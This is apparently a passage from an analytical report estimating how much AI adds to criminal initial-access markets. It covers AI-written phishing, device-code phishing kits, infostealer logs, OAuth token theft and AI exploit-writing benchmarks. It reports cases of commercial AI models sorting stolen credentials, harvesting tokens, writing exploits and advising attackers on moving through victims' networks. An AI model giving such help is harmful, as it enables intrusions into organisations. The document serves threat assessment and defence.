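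At $0.03 each, 10,000 messages cost $300. That is $40 per foothold in the AI column, compared with Darkweb IQ's latest average selling price of $439. An attacker would also have to pay for domains, a phishing kit and someone's time. Writing individual emails by hand at seven minutes each would take almost 1,200 hours. AI makes such a campaign affordable even when very few messages succeed. But with the phishing-resistant login, the messages alone would cost $800 per foothold, more than the average sale brings in.

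The example also counts accounts, and a second account at the same company is worth less to a broker than a first account at a new one. If an attacker writes once to each of a company's 5,000 employees, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the generic campaign has a 78% chance of producing at least one foothold and the AI campaign has a 98% chance. At a company with 100 employees, AI raises the chance from about 3% to 7%. A large increase in captured accounts can therefore mean a much smaller increase in the number of large companies to which criminals can sell access.

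### Calls, help desks and stolen sessions

Attackers are also moving away from email. ZeroFox forecasts that phishing by voice and workplace chat, aimed at help desks and password resets, will very likely grow faster than email phishing in 2027. It cites Microsoft for its main figure. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that weekly malicious call attempts over Teams, the company's workplace chat and calling service, were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026.

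Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline*, which draws on the same data, says that weekly attempts have grown by about 80% since January, so they must already have been more than five times the mid-2025 level then. The figures cover only attempts that Microsoft detected, and they don't show how many callers used AI or how many succeeded.

In one common approach, described by Microsoft, attackers sign a target up for thousands of newsletters, then contact them over Teams, posing as IT support and offering to fix the flood of email. The caller persuades the victim to install a remote access tool, which gives the attacker control of the computer. That control can be a foothold, without a fake login page or a stolen password. But somebody has to hold the conversation, so this method takes more labour per target than email unless AI can make the calls convincingly.

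Other attackers steal session tokens from people who have already passed the second factor, then use the tokens or resell them. The next section covers that trade.

### EvilTokens

EvilTokens is a phishing kit that criminals can rent over Telegram to break into Microsoft 365 accounts. It uses device code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for devices such as smart TVs and printers. The attacker starts a login and tricks the victim into approving it on Microsoft's real website, where the victim also completes the second factor. Microsoft then issues access tokens to the attacker. Even a security key might not help, because the victim is on the real site.

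The EvilTokens service starts at about $600, according to Paubox's *EvilTokens device code phishing attacks surge 1,380%*. Selling two footholds at $439 each would recover that. Okta's *Device code phishing* says the service supplies low-skilled criminals with infrastructure, lures and tools for avoiding detection, so buyers get help with delivering the lures and getting past second-factor authentication as well as with the writing.

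AI's part in this is less clear. Petri's *EvilTokens Phishing Kit Uses Microsoft Device Codes to Bypass MFA* describes the operation as a blend of automation and AI, and Paubox says no two of its lures are identical, which defeats filters that look for repeated text. But WeLiveSecurity's *EvilTokens phishing doesn't steal password* contrasts the kit with AI-polished phishing emails, because the kit's main advantage is its use of the real login page. An attacker could exploit that page with a message written without AI.

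Device code phishing was also growing before EvilTokens appeared in February 2026. Microsoft found that 93% of the cases it observed in the year to June 2025 came in the last six months. But the kit seems to have made the technique far more common. Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026) reports that researchers attribute a notable rise in attacks to it. Paubox puts the increase at 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, with two large waves accounting for more than half of the incidents.

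The number of accounts the kit opened is harder to determine. Paubox, relaying BleepingComputer, says that EvilTokens had compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks of its launch. Apostol, in *EvilTokens*, writes only that criminals used it against more than 340 organisations in March 2026. If all 340 were compromised over those five weeks, that would be about 68 a week. Darkweb IQ counted about 171 private offers of access a week on average in 2025, so one kit could have added up to 40% to that number if its users had sold every foothold.

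They probably sold far fewer. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* examines a control panel that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens and gives its users tools for keeping access, reading email, copying files and committing payment fraud. Someone who can use a stolen mailbox to redirect a payment may have no reason to sell the mailbox. Microsoft's 2025 report also found that attacks led to this kind of email fraud more often than to ransomware, at 21% against 16%.

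### Have successful break-ins increased?

Counts of successful compromises would be better evidence than counts of attempts, but most of the available figures are shares of investigated incidents. In Microsoft's incident response work, the share of cases that began with phishing fell from 8% in the year to June 2024 to 6% in the year to June 2025. Social engineering, which Microsoft counts separately, rose from 8% to 10%, so the combined share stayed at 16%. This is consistent with a shift from email to other kinds of deception, but there is no sign here that AI increased deception's share of break-ins. The number of successful deceptions could still have risen if other kinds of break-in grew at the same rate.

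Mandiant and Rapid7 also attributed only about 5–6% of their 2025 cases to email phishing or social engineering, but they may have counted some phished passwords as stolen or valid credentials.

Microsoft also reports that identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggests that AI-written lures may be part of the reason. This is weak evidence about phishing, because more than 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft sees are password guessing, which requires no lure. The possible compromise of 340 organisations is more direct evidence of harm, but there is no earlier count to compare it with, and the reports differ on whether the figure counts compromises at all.

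### Did prose ever limit phishing?

A sceptic could argue that filters, sender reputation and phishing-resistant login limit the number of successful phishing attacks more than bad writing ever did, and that AI has improved a part of the process that already worked well enough.

Trends in email volume partly support this. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Paubox, 7.6 billion in the second, even though AI writing was cheap and widely available throughout. Crane Authentication, a contributor to the industry group APWG (2026), also saw slightly less phishing by web link in early 2026, while telephone fraud kept rising. Microsoft found that Tycoon2FA, a rented phishing service, didn't regain its former scale after an operation to disrupt it, and that no single replacement matched it. If writing had been the main constraint, criminals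 with the same language models should have found the service easier to replace.

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, many mail programs blocked the original spam, and the team sent its emails in batches of ten to avoid filters. Language models can help defenders too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the team's phishing emails, identified 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show how often it would block legitimate mail, and a company that handles millions of messages could not tolerate even a small error rate.

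AI can weaken some of these defences as well as improve the prose, which is the best reply to the sceptic. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Attackers can also avoid email filters by using Teams. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* quotes Microsoft as warning that Teams traffic typically bypasses them. Falling volume doesn't prove that phishing is producing less access, because a personalised campaign needs fewer messages for the same number of clicks, and Microsoft can count only the messages it detects.

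The reply is convincing about filters that judge a message by its text, but less convincing about sender reputation, because Czybik and colleagues think the sender names they reused would have been enough to identify their campaign. The reply also does not show that AI gets attackers past the second factor. EvilTokens does that by exploiting a login feature, which organisations could restrict however well the lures are written. For now, AI's clearest contribution is making personalised email cheap enough to send in bulk, which in the university test raised clicks by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. A tenfold rise in footholds would also require attackers to get past the second factor more often or deliver far more messages without being blocked.

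## What does AI add to the trade in stolen passwords and sessions?

Criminals already hold huge numbers of stolen session tokens, mostly from infostealer logs. Victims usually run the malware that produces these logs themselves, thinking it is cracked software or a game cheat. Ruellan (2026), in *Tracking What Works*, reports that criminals have shared more than 110 million infostealer logs on underground platforms over the past five years.

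AI could therefore add footholds without stealing anything new. It could find usable logins that criminals overlook, or test them before they stop working.

### How large the stock is

Flashpoint counted 11.1 million infected machines in 2025, with 3.3 billion stolen credentials, session cookies, cloud tokens and personal records, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports 7.4 million machines and 1.7 billion stolen items for the first half of 2026. If that pace holds, 2026 will have a third more infected machines than 2025 but only about 3% more stolen items, because the average number of items stolen per machine fell from about 300 to 230.

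Many of these items are not passwords. SpyCloud, which recovers stolen data from criminal sources, counted 13.2 million infections and 642.4 million credentials in 2025, according to a summary on daily.dev. That is about 49 credentials per infected machine, a sixth of Flashpoint's figure.

Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026) covers 18.7 million logs from January to November 2025, far more than Flashpoint's 11.1 million machines. Flare, which monitors criminal markets, says it can't tell new logs from recycled ones, which may explain part of the gap. Flare reports a 20% fall from 23.6 million logs in 2024, but its 2025 figure leaves out December. If the 2024 figure covers the whole year, the monthly average fell by only about 14%.

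### Why most of it opens nothing

Infostealers infect whoever downloads them, so most logs are full of shopping, gaming and social media accounts. Flare searched logs for passwords to 16 services that companies use to sign staff in to many applications at once, and found them in 2.05 million logs, or 11%. About 1.17 million of those also held a session cookie for such a service, although Flare warns that it can't link cookies to companies as reliably as it can link passwords.

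The share depends heavily on what counts as corporate. The title of Flare's *One Out of Four Infostealer Victims Have Corporate Infrastructure Access* implies 25%, while TechIntelPro's *Flare introduces Foretrace for employee identity risk monitoring* cites a Flare figure of 48%. The share also depends on the bait. Half of the infections from fake business software included corporate credentials, compared with 16% of those from gaming downloads. Flare benefits from high numbers because it sells protection against these exposures, but the 11% is based on a deliberately strict definition.

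By that definition, the valuable part of the stock is growing. Flare found about 18% more logs with enterprise logins per month in 2025 than in 2024, again assuming that the 2024 figure covers twelve months. Flare suggests that the main reason is companies' adoption of centralised logins, which has nothing to do with attackers' use of AI.

A stolen session is useful only until it expires or the service cancels it. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined logs from 5,871 infected machines, which a vendor had released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. The expiry date had not passed for 71% of the 2,491 Microsoft tokens, 94% of the Google tokens and 29% of the tokens for the AI company Anthropic. Okta only compared dates and didn't try the tokens, so it can't tell how many the services had already cancelled. The Google and Microsoft figures also include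 tokens for personal accounts.

Passwords have no such date, so someone has to test them. Flare's software checked more than 10,000 exposed credentials against the live staff directories of over 100 customers, and just over 1% still worked (MacDonald, *Validating Thousands of Credentials at Scale*, 2026). Most of the rest were old passwords, accounts of people who had left years ago, or duplicates. In Flare's earlier checks, about 2% worked (Crowdfund Insider, *Flare's Identity Exposure Management Targets Stolen Identity Credential Attacks*, 2025).

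A criminal with fresh logs might do better than 1%, because Flare's checks include old leaks and companies that pay for monitoring probably reset passwords sooner than others. The rate was 2.26% among organisations where at least one exposed login worked, and 4.38% among security providers that manage mostly small clients. These figures are higher partly because they leave out every customer with no working logins. A criminal with a working password still lacks a foothold if the company also asks for a second factor.

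Flare's own forecast does not account for this problem. Flare predicts that by mid-2026 one in seven infections will yield "valid enterprise credentials", but it lists among its limitations that it cannot determine how many credentials remain valid. The forecast therefore covers logs that contain enterprise credentials of any age.

### Sorting with scripts and with language models

Someone who buys a batch of logs has to find the logins to company systems, work out which employer each belongs to and judge how much it would sell for. Ordinary scripts are already good at finding the logins. Flare picked its 2.05 million logs out of 18.7 million by matching web addresses against a list of login services and looking for markers that only business accounts carry. Criminals have similar tools, and Okta shows one for selecting session tokens for particular AI services.

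The employer is often easy to identify too, because its name is in the work email address. A script can then look up the company's revenue.

A language model could help with the cases that remain. For example, a freelance bookkeeper might save a client's VPN login under a personal email address, in a browser that mostly stores logins for family shopping accounts. A person could probably identify the client from the browsing history and file names, but nobody would do that for a million logs. A model could, and it could also flag obscure companies that matter because of whom they supply.

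The most direct evidence of a criminal trying something like this comes from Anthropic (2025), the maker of Claude. One user connected Claude to infostealer logs and had it label the websites that victims visited, for example as "GAME" or "DARK", rank the sites by how often they were visited, and build profiles of the victims' behaviour. The user showed off the results on the XSS forum, where brokers also advertised.

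The case is too limited to show the transformation in how criminals analyse stolen data that Anthropic describes. Sorting people by their browsing habits might help a scammer choose a victim, but Anthropic doesn't report that the user found any corporate logins, linked anyone to an employer or sold access. A lookup table of popular websites could also have done much of the sorting.

Academic work shows that language models can handle such data in bulk, though for defence. Ruellan, who works at Flare, used one on 53,896 logs to extract what each victim had been trying to download, then grouped the infections into 177 campaigns. A smaller model, trained to name the product or game that the bait imitated, was right 93% of the time, but its F1 score, which here reflects mistakes on rarer names, was only 0.684. Employers are also numerous, and most appear rarely in the data, so a small model could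 make similar mistakes with them. A larger one would probably do better, but Ruellan didn't test either on employers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer to the access trade. It describes several operators Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The operators tested the keys, logins and sessions they found and graded them for resale value. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials.

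Even there, conventional software did an important part of the searching. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that looks for passwords and keys left in code. Those searches and a second stream of stolen developer tokens supplied the credentials for most of the operator's confirmed breaches. Anthropic doesn't say how many more useful credentials AI helped the group find. It says it chose its most notable cases, so they can't show how common the practice is.

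These few cases are weak evidence of a change in the whole market. Ian Gray, Flashpoint's vice president of intelligence, told Help Net Security that criminals are exploring systems that test stolen credentials across many services and adjust after failures. He said unreliable tools and the difficulty of making them work together still limit these systems.

### Credential stuffing

Criminals automated credential stuffing long before language models, and infostealer logs now supply many of the passwords they try. In February 2026 the security firm Defused Cyber caught someone trying real corporate logins on decoy gateways. Analysts matched 77% of 70 captured credentials to infostealer logs, according to VPNCentral's *Infostealers Drive Brute-Force Attacks on Corporate SSO Gateways*. The decoys had no real accounts, so they can't show how often the same attempts succeeded elsewhere.

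Few measured success rates exist for credential stuffing. The closest figures for corporate logins are Flare's, at about 2% in October 2025 and just over 1% in April 2026. Like stuffing, Flare's checks try leaked passwords on a company's accounts, but the company runs the test itself, so no bot check or lockout blocks the attempts. No comparable rate seems to exist for stuffing with AI.

Someone normally has to configure a credential-stuffing tool for each login page and repair it when the page changes. An AI agent could read the page and do this itself, which would make unusual login systems worth trying. But 79% of the logs with enterprise logins in Flare's data include one for Microsoft's service, so a criminal who can handle that system can already try most of the valuable logs.

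Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. AI can solve some of them, but criminals can already pay to have them solved. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used AI for much of its hacking but relied on commercial CAPTCHA solvers to register fake accounts. Buying the answers may have been easier than using AI.

Guessing password variants could matter more, because it might open accounts whose current passwords aren't on any leaked list. The survey *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes PassGPT, a model that learns patterns in passwords and can generate guesses with a set length or certain fixed characters. Such a model might turn an employee's old password into a short list of likely replacements.

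Suppose a criminal has 10,000 exposed corporate credentials, of which 100 still work. Suppose 1,000 of the others belong to current employees who have changed their passwords, and AI guesses 5% of their new passwords before the accounts lock. The criminal would have 150 working logins instead of 100. The 1,000 and the 5% are assumptions, and the gain would disappear if a second factor blocked the additional logins.

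This kind of guessing is plausible because many people reuse passwords. Four in ten corporate users have reused an exposed password, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. This is consistent with Flare's 1% because SpyCloud counts people who have reused a password anywhere, while Flare counts exposed credentials that open a particular company account today.

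### One theft, many customers

Companies often connect their software services so that one can read data from another. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a stored permission that works without anyone logging in. A supplier may hold such tokens for hundreds of customers, so one break-in at the supplier can expose all of those customers.

Salesloft Drift, a chat assistant for sales teams, was connected to many companies' accounts at Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thief used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might open the victims' other systems, which Larsen and colleagues think was the main purpose of the theft. Larsen told CyberScoop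 that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

The Drift thefts affected Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships. In November 2025, attackers used Gainsight's own connection to Salesforce to reach its customers (Security Boulevard, *Salesforce*, 2025). The order of events suggests that secrets from the Drift thefts helped with this attack. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts (SiliconANGLE, *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances*, 2025), but Gainsight's chief executive said he knew of only a handful of customers whose data had been affected (OpenText Cybersecurity Community, *Gainsight expands impacted customer list following Salesforce security alert*). The number of accounts exposed can evidently be much larger than the number from which data is stolen.

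In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, a market intelligence service, and collected its customers' tokens. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* lists Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack among the connected services. The attackers got in with a single old, unused test credential that nobody had disabled, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data*.

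Help Net Security links all three thefts to people using the ShinyHunters name. The link is less certain for Klue, because IANS Research's *Hackers Exploit Klue to Steal Salesforce Data* (2026) reports that a group calling itself Icarus claimed the attack before ShinyHunters did.

AI doesn't appear to have been necessary for any of this. The thieves copied Drift customers' data with a Python tool and Klue customers' data with a Python script. In at least one Klue customer's system, the script sent almost a thousand queries in 15 minutes, according to ReliaQuest's *Threat spotlight integration abused in CRM data theft*. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) explains that such queries often look like a connected application's normal work and don't trigger the usual sign-in warnings.

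The best evidence that AI can speed up token theft at scale comes from one of Anthropic's 2026 cases. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. But that is about 50 sets per company, and a broker can't sell each set for the same company as a separate foothold.

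The 700 organisations in the Drift case equal about 27% of the number of private access offers that Darkweb IQ counted from July to September 2025. If thieves sold such tokens one customer at a time, a single supplier could noticeably enlarge the market. But the tokens mainly gave access to customer records, which are more useful for data theft and extortion than for encrypting a network. Such tokens can also all be cancelled at once. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token on 20 August, two days after the last known theft. Access to a supplier is still valuable while it lasts. ZeroFox expects it to sell at a premium, and brokers may come to treat it as a separate product.

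### Raw material, sorting or validity?

About 11% of the 18.7 million logs in Flare's 2025 data contain an enterprise login. If 1% of those logins still work, there would be roughly 20,000 working logins, about twice the 10,800 footholds that Darkweb IQ and ZeroFox saw on offer in 2025. This comparison overstates how many footholds the logs could supply, because it includes duplicate logs, ignores two-factor authentication, and separately counts many logins that belong to the same companies.

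Vendors give away thousands of logs to advertise their subscriptions, so a shortage of logs is not what limits the trade. Even with so many available, stolen credentials are not the main way into companies. Verizon's annual review, which covers breaches investigated by many organisations, attributes 13% of incidents to credential abuse and 31% to exploited vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal (2026). As with the other firms' figures, these shares could differ depending on how phished passwords are classified.

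AI could improve the sorting of logs somewhat, but not by much. If criminals now find only the 11% of logs with an enterprise login, and AI found every log in Flare's broadest category, 48%, they would have about four times as many to test. Many of the additional logins would probably open a single application instead of a whole company's systems. Flare also found the 48% by examining the logs itself, so existing tools can already find at least some of these logs.

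Cost is not much of an obstacle either. If a model could read a log for $0.03, the price of one personalised email in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, reading all 18.7 million would cost about $560,000, or roughly $27 for each working login. Reading only the 11% that a script had already selected would cut this to $3 per login. Both figures are small compared with the average foothold price of $439.

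The tightest limit is that few exposed credentials work. About 99 of every 100 that Flare tested failed. AI can't reopen the account of someone who left the company years ago, but it could help criminals test a login before its owner changes the password, or use a session before it expires. In Okta's sample, even instant sorting would have increased the number of unexpired Microsoft tokens by only about 41%, from 1,763 to 2,491. Speed might matter more for passwords and for tokens that companies cancel early, but nobody has measured how quickly those stop working.

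The evidence on how fast criminals already move is ambiguous. MacDonald cites Verizon's 2025 report for a gap of two days between a credential appearing for sale and a ransomware attack. Verizon's 2026 report found that half of ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had that leak within 95 days before the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). But leaks are so common that the timing could easily be a coincidence. Flare's median customer saw about 60 exposed credentials a month, or roughly 190 in 95 days, and few of those companies can have suffered a ransomware attack each time.

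Better sorting could still make a large difference in cases like Klue. A script that ranks logins by company revenue would have put an old test account at a small software supplier near the bottom of the list. A language model with information about which suppliers hold tokens for other companies might have put it near the top, although the login would have been useless if Klue had disabled it.

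## Can AI break into firewalls and VPN gateways in bulk?

Criminals can also get into a company's network by attacking the firewalls and VPN gateways that guard it. These devices suit bulk attacks because they must be reachable from the internet and because thousands of companies may run the same model, so a method that works on one can work on many. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which tracks the vulnerabilities attackers exploit, told Cybersecurity Dive that owners often maintain these devices poorly and leave many of them in service for years without updates. Mandiant notes that they typically lack the detection software that companies run on laptops and servers, so an intruder may go unnoticed.

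An attacker can get into a firewall or VPN gateway by exploiting a flaw in its software, or by logging in with a weak or reused password. Patching the flaw stops the exploit but doesn't stop someone who has the password from logging in. AI could also help with the two methods to different degrees. Writing a working exploit for each flaw has always taken rare skill. Trying common passwords on a long list of addresses takes almost no skill, and scripts have done it for decades.

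VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) covers 181 edge-device flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, about a fifth of the 884 exploited flaws of all kinds that Garrity (2026) counted for that year in *State of Exploitation 2026*. Nearly half of the 181 affect devices that their makers no longer support, so most owners of those devices will probably never get a patch. But many of the targets are home routers, which interest criminals who build botnets (networks of hijacked machines) more than they interest ransomware crews.

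### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

A software maker that fixes a flaw usually publishes a notice with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong. If AI were helping them turn patches into exploits, they should be exploiting more flaws, and sooner after publication.

The data for early 2026 are mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws first known to be exploited between January and June. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

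The median includes only flaws that attackers exploited, however old. It can fall because a half-year includes fewer old flaws, even if attackers aren't exploiting new ones any faster. The steady count of about 200 is better evidence on speed, and it shows no acceleration so far. But evidence of exploitation often arrives late, so the 2026 figures may still rise.

Mandiant puts the mean time to exploit for 2025 at about minus seven days, which means that, on average, attackers exploited flaws about a week before the maker released a patch. Google's average for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security. A few extreme cases can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days.

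Attackers do sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch is released. They were exploiting one in Cisco's firewall management software by 26 January 2026, and Cisco released a patch 37 days later, on 4 March, according to Team Cymru's *Cyber Security Intelligence* (2026). Those attackers had found or bought the flaw without seeing a patch. Using AI to read patches therefore can't explain such cases or a negative mean.

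AI that finds unknown flaws might break into firewalls and VPN gateways in bulk, but there is little sign of this yet. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general.

Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. VulnCheck's broader count of early exploitation hardly changed between those years, so the doubling may partly reflect which flaws Rapid7 tracks. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* attributes 38% of break-ins in early 2026 to exploits. It says exploits overtook social engineering, and suggests that attackers find AI-enabled exploitation easier than deceiving people. But in Rapid7's annual figures for 2025, social engineering was a minor cause and valid accounts were the most common one.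 The two reports evidently classify cases differently, so the 38% doesn't prove that exploits' share rose, let alone that AI caused a rise.

None of these counts measures footholds. A crew that uses one exploit on 10,000 firewalls adds one flaw to VulnCheck's list, the same as a crew that uses it once. AI could be increasing the number of devices attacked per flaw without changing the number of flaws.

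### Can AI write the exploits?

Researchers have tested this repeatedly, with success rates from about 5% to 87%. The highest rate comes from an early experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, according to *FORGE* (2026). The sample was small, and later tests used larger and often harder sets.

CVE-GENIE, the system presented in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), downloads the vulnerable software, sets it up and attacks it. *FORGE* reports that CVE-GENIE succeeded with 51% of 841 flaws, at $2.77 per flaw. The system needs the source code, which is easy to get for open-source projects but not for most commercial firewalls. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result was 13%. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) helps explain the difference. On 80 real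 flaws, agents coped well with simple software libraries but consistently failed with services that had several connected parts and required a login. A VPN gateway is much more like such a service than a simple library.

| Test | Target | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | 841 flaws in available code | 51% | $2.77 per flaw |
| CVE-Bench | 40 flaws in web applications | 13% | – |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, GLM-5.3 | 869 exploit tasks | 18% | $20.91 per task |
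| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 patches | 44% | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 patches | 38% | about $2,000 per exploit |
| He and colleagues | 30 flaws in network devices, 5 models | 5% | $0.89 per run |

*Best published result for each test, except the last row, which combines all five models. A dash means no published cost.*

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a real edge device. It tested five models on known flaws, mostly in home and small-office routers, and gave them only each flaw's CVE number. The agent had to find the device's software, run it in an emulator and trigger the flaw. Agents succeeded in eight of 150 combinations of flaw and model. In 45% of runs the agent wrote its own imitation of the device and attacked that instead. The set contained one business firewall, made by Zyxel, and no model reproduced its flaw.

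This result probably understates what a criminal could do. Most of the difficulty lay in getting the device's software to run without the hardware, which a criminal can avoid by buying a second-hand firewall or trying the exploit on someone else's. The five models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He and colleagues give two very different counts of runs lost to technical faults, 15 and 81. The average cost of $0.89 per run includes two models that were free to use, while the other three averaged between $1.25 and $1.92.

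Mythos Preview has had much more success with browsers and operating systems. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models recent security patches. Mythos Preview, the most capable, turned eight of 18 Firefox patches into working exploits. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, for $15,700 in total. Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they were testing their own company's product. The tests also did not include a full break-in. The Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox exploits worked against one component rather than the whole browser.

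In May 2026, this ability seemed limited to a model the public couldn't use. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview, the restricted model, took full control in 18 cases, while publicly available models couldn't do so reliably. By the autumn, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

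*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) had several agents work on each flaw at once. With this setup, GLM-5.3 solved 157 of 869 tasks, more than GPT-5.5, which solved 129 at $35.43 per task attempted. Including failed attempts, each working exploit cost about $116 with GLM-5.3 and $239 with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 is downloadable, which matters for crime because users can remove such a model's safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out.

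### Cheaper exploits and rarer devices

Exploits for edge devices cost $30,000 to $100,000, according to the security firm TrendAI. At Darkweb IQ's latest average of $439 per foothold, a broker would have to sell between 69 and 228 footholds to recover that cost. If the exploit cost $2,000 to make, the broker would have to sell five. This comparison favors AI, because TrendAI's prices probably include exploits for flaws that had no patch, while the AI tests mostly start from a patch.

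Cheap exploits could still change which devices are worth attacking. Few brokers would spend $30,000 on an exploit for a gateway that only 300 companies use, but many might spend $2,000. AI might also let more criminals use flaws that have no published exploit. VulnCheck (2026) found that a third of the new flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Only crews that could write an exploit, or knew someone who could, were able to use those flaws.

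For most flaws, though, a lack of exploit code doesn't hold attackers back. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, but attackers had used only 1% of that year's flaws by December. VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in exploit code to AI and describes the AI-generated code as low quality.

### The ten-minute claim

In September 2025, Check Point warned that criminals were discussing HexStrike-AI, an open-source framework that lets language models operate security tools. The criminals hoped to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix gateways, and Check Point suggested it might cut the time needed to exploit them from days to under 10 minutes.

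Nobody appears to have published a timed attack that confirms the ten-minute claim, which rested on forum posts and on what the tool was designed to do. Finding a vulnerable gateway and running a ready-made exploit on it in ten minutes is plausible, but ordinary scripts could already do that. Writing the exploit that quickly is much less plausible. Mythos Preview needed almost an hour for its fastest Firefox exploit in 2026, even though it had the patch and nobody was trying to stop it.

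### The 600 FortiGate firewalls

The best-documented AI-assisted bulk attack on edge devices relied on guessing passwords. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker scanned the internet for the firewalls' administration pages, which the owners had left exposed without a second login factor, and tried commonly reused passwords on them. AWS saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws.

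AI wrote most of the attacker's tools and planned much of the operation. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write scripts, plan attacks and suggest commands, and the other for advice on moving through particular networks. In one case, the attacker gave the second service a victim's entire network layout, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines.

Breaking into a firewall could also give the attacker staff VPN passwords and a map of the internal network, since the stolen configuration files could contain both. The attacker used AI-written scripts to decrypt and sort these files, then logged in as an ordinary user and tried to take over the network. At several organisations, the attacker got far enough to copy the complete database of staff credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware crews do before encrypting data.

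The operation mostly failed against all but easy targets. The attacker's notes list patched services, closed ports and flaws that didn't affect the victim's version of the operating system. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when conditions changed, repair an exploit that failed or compile a new one. The attacker usually moved on to another victim instead.

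AWS reports no sale of access, no ransom demand and no encrypted data. It suspects a financial motive because the targeting was indiscriminate and the methods were unsophisticated, which is a reasonable inference but not proof. If the attacker had sold access to each firewall separately, they would have supplied about 108 footholds a week. Darkweb IQ counted 675 private offers in January 2026, or about 152 a week, so one unskilled attacker could have increased that supply by around 70%. The actual increase would have been smaller, because some of the firewalls belonged to the same organisations.

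AWS thinks the attacker would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is convincing for the custom tools and the work inside victims' networks, but less so for the 600 break-ins themselves, because scanning for login pages and trying common passwords needs only a simple script. AI may have enabled this attacker to write one, but many criminals could already do so without it.

The evidence on the FortiGate campaign is unusually detailed because the attacker left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. But it comes from one company's account of one careless attacker, and a more careful attacker might have achieved more. In another case, described by Lawfare, an attacker gave Claude vague instructions, and Claude found possible flaws, wrote exploit code and checked that the access worked. The failures in the FortiGate campaign may therefore be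 due as much to how this attacker used AI as to the models' limits.

### Ten thousand vulnerable firewalls

Speed matters less than it seems, because each flaw affects a limited number of devices. Suppose a maker releases a patch for a flaw in 10,000 firewalls. TrendAI says defenders take 30 days on average to patch. If each unpatched firewall has the same chance of being patched each day, the number still vulnerable after t days is 10,000 × e^(−t/30). Suppose also an attacker with a working exploit can try it on every firewall within hours, as mass-scanning tools allow.

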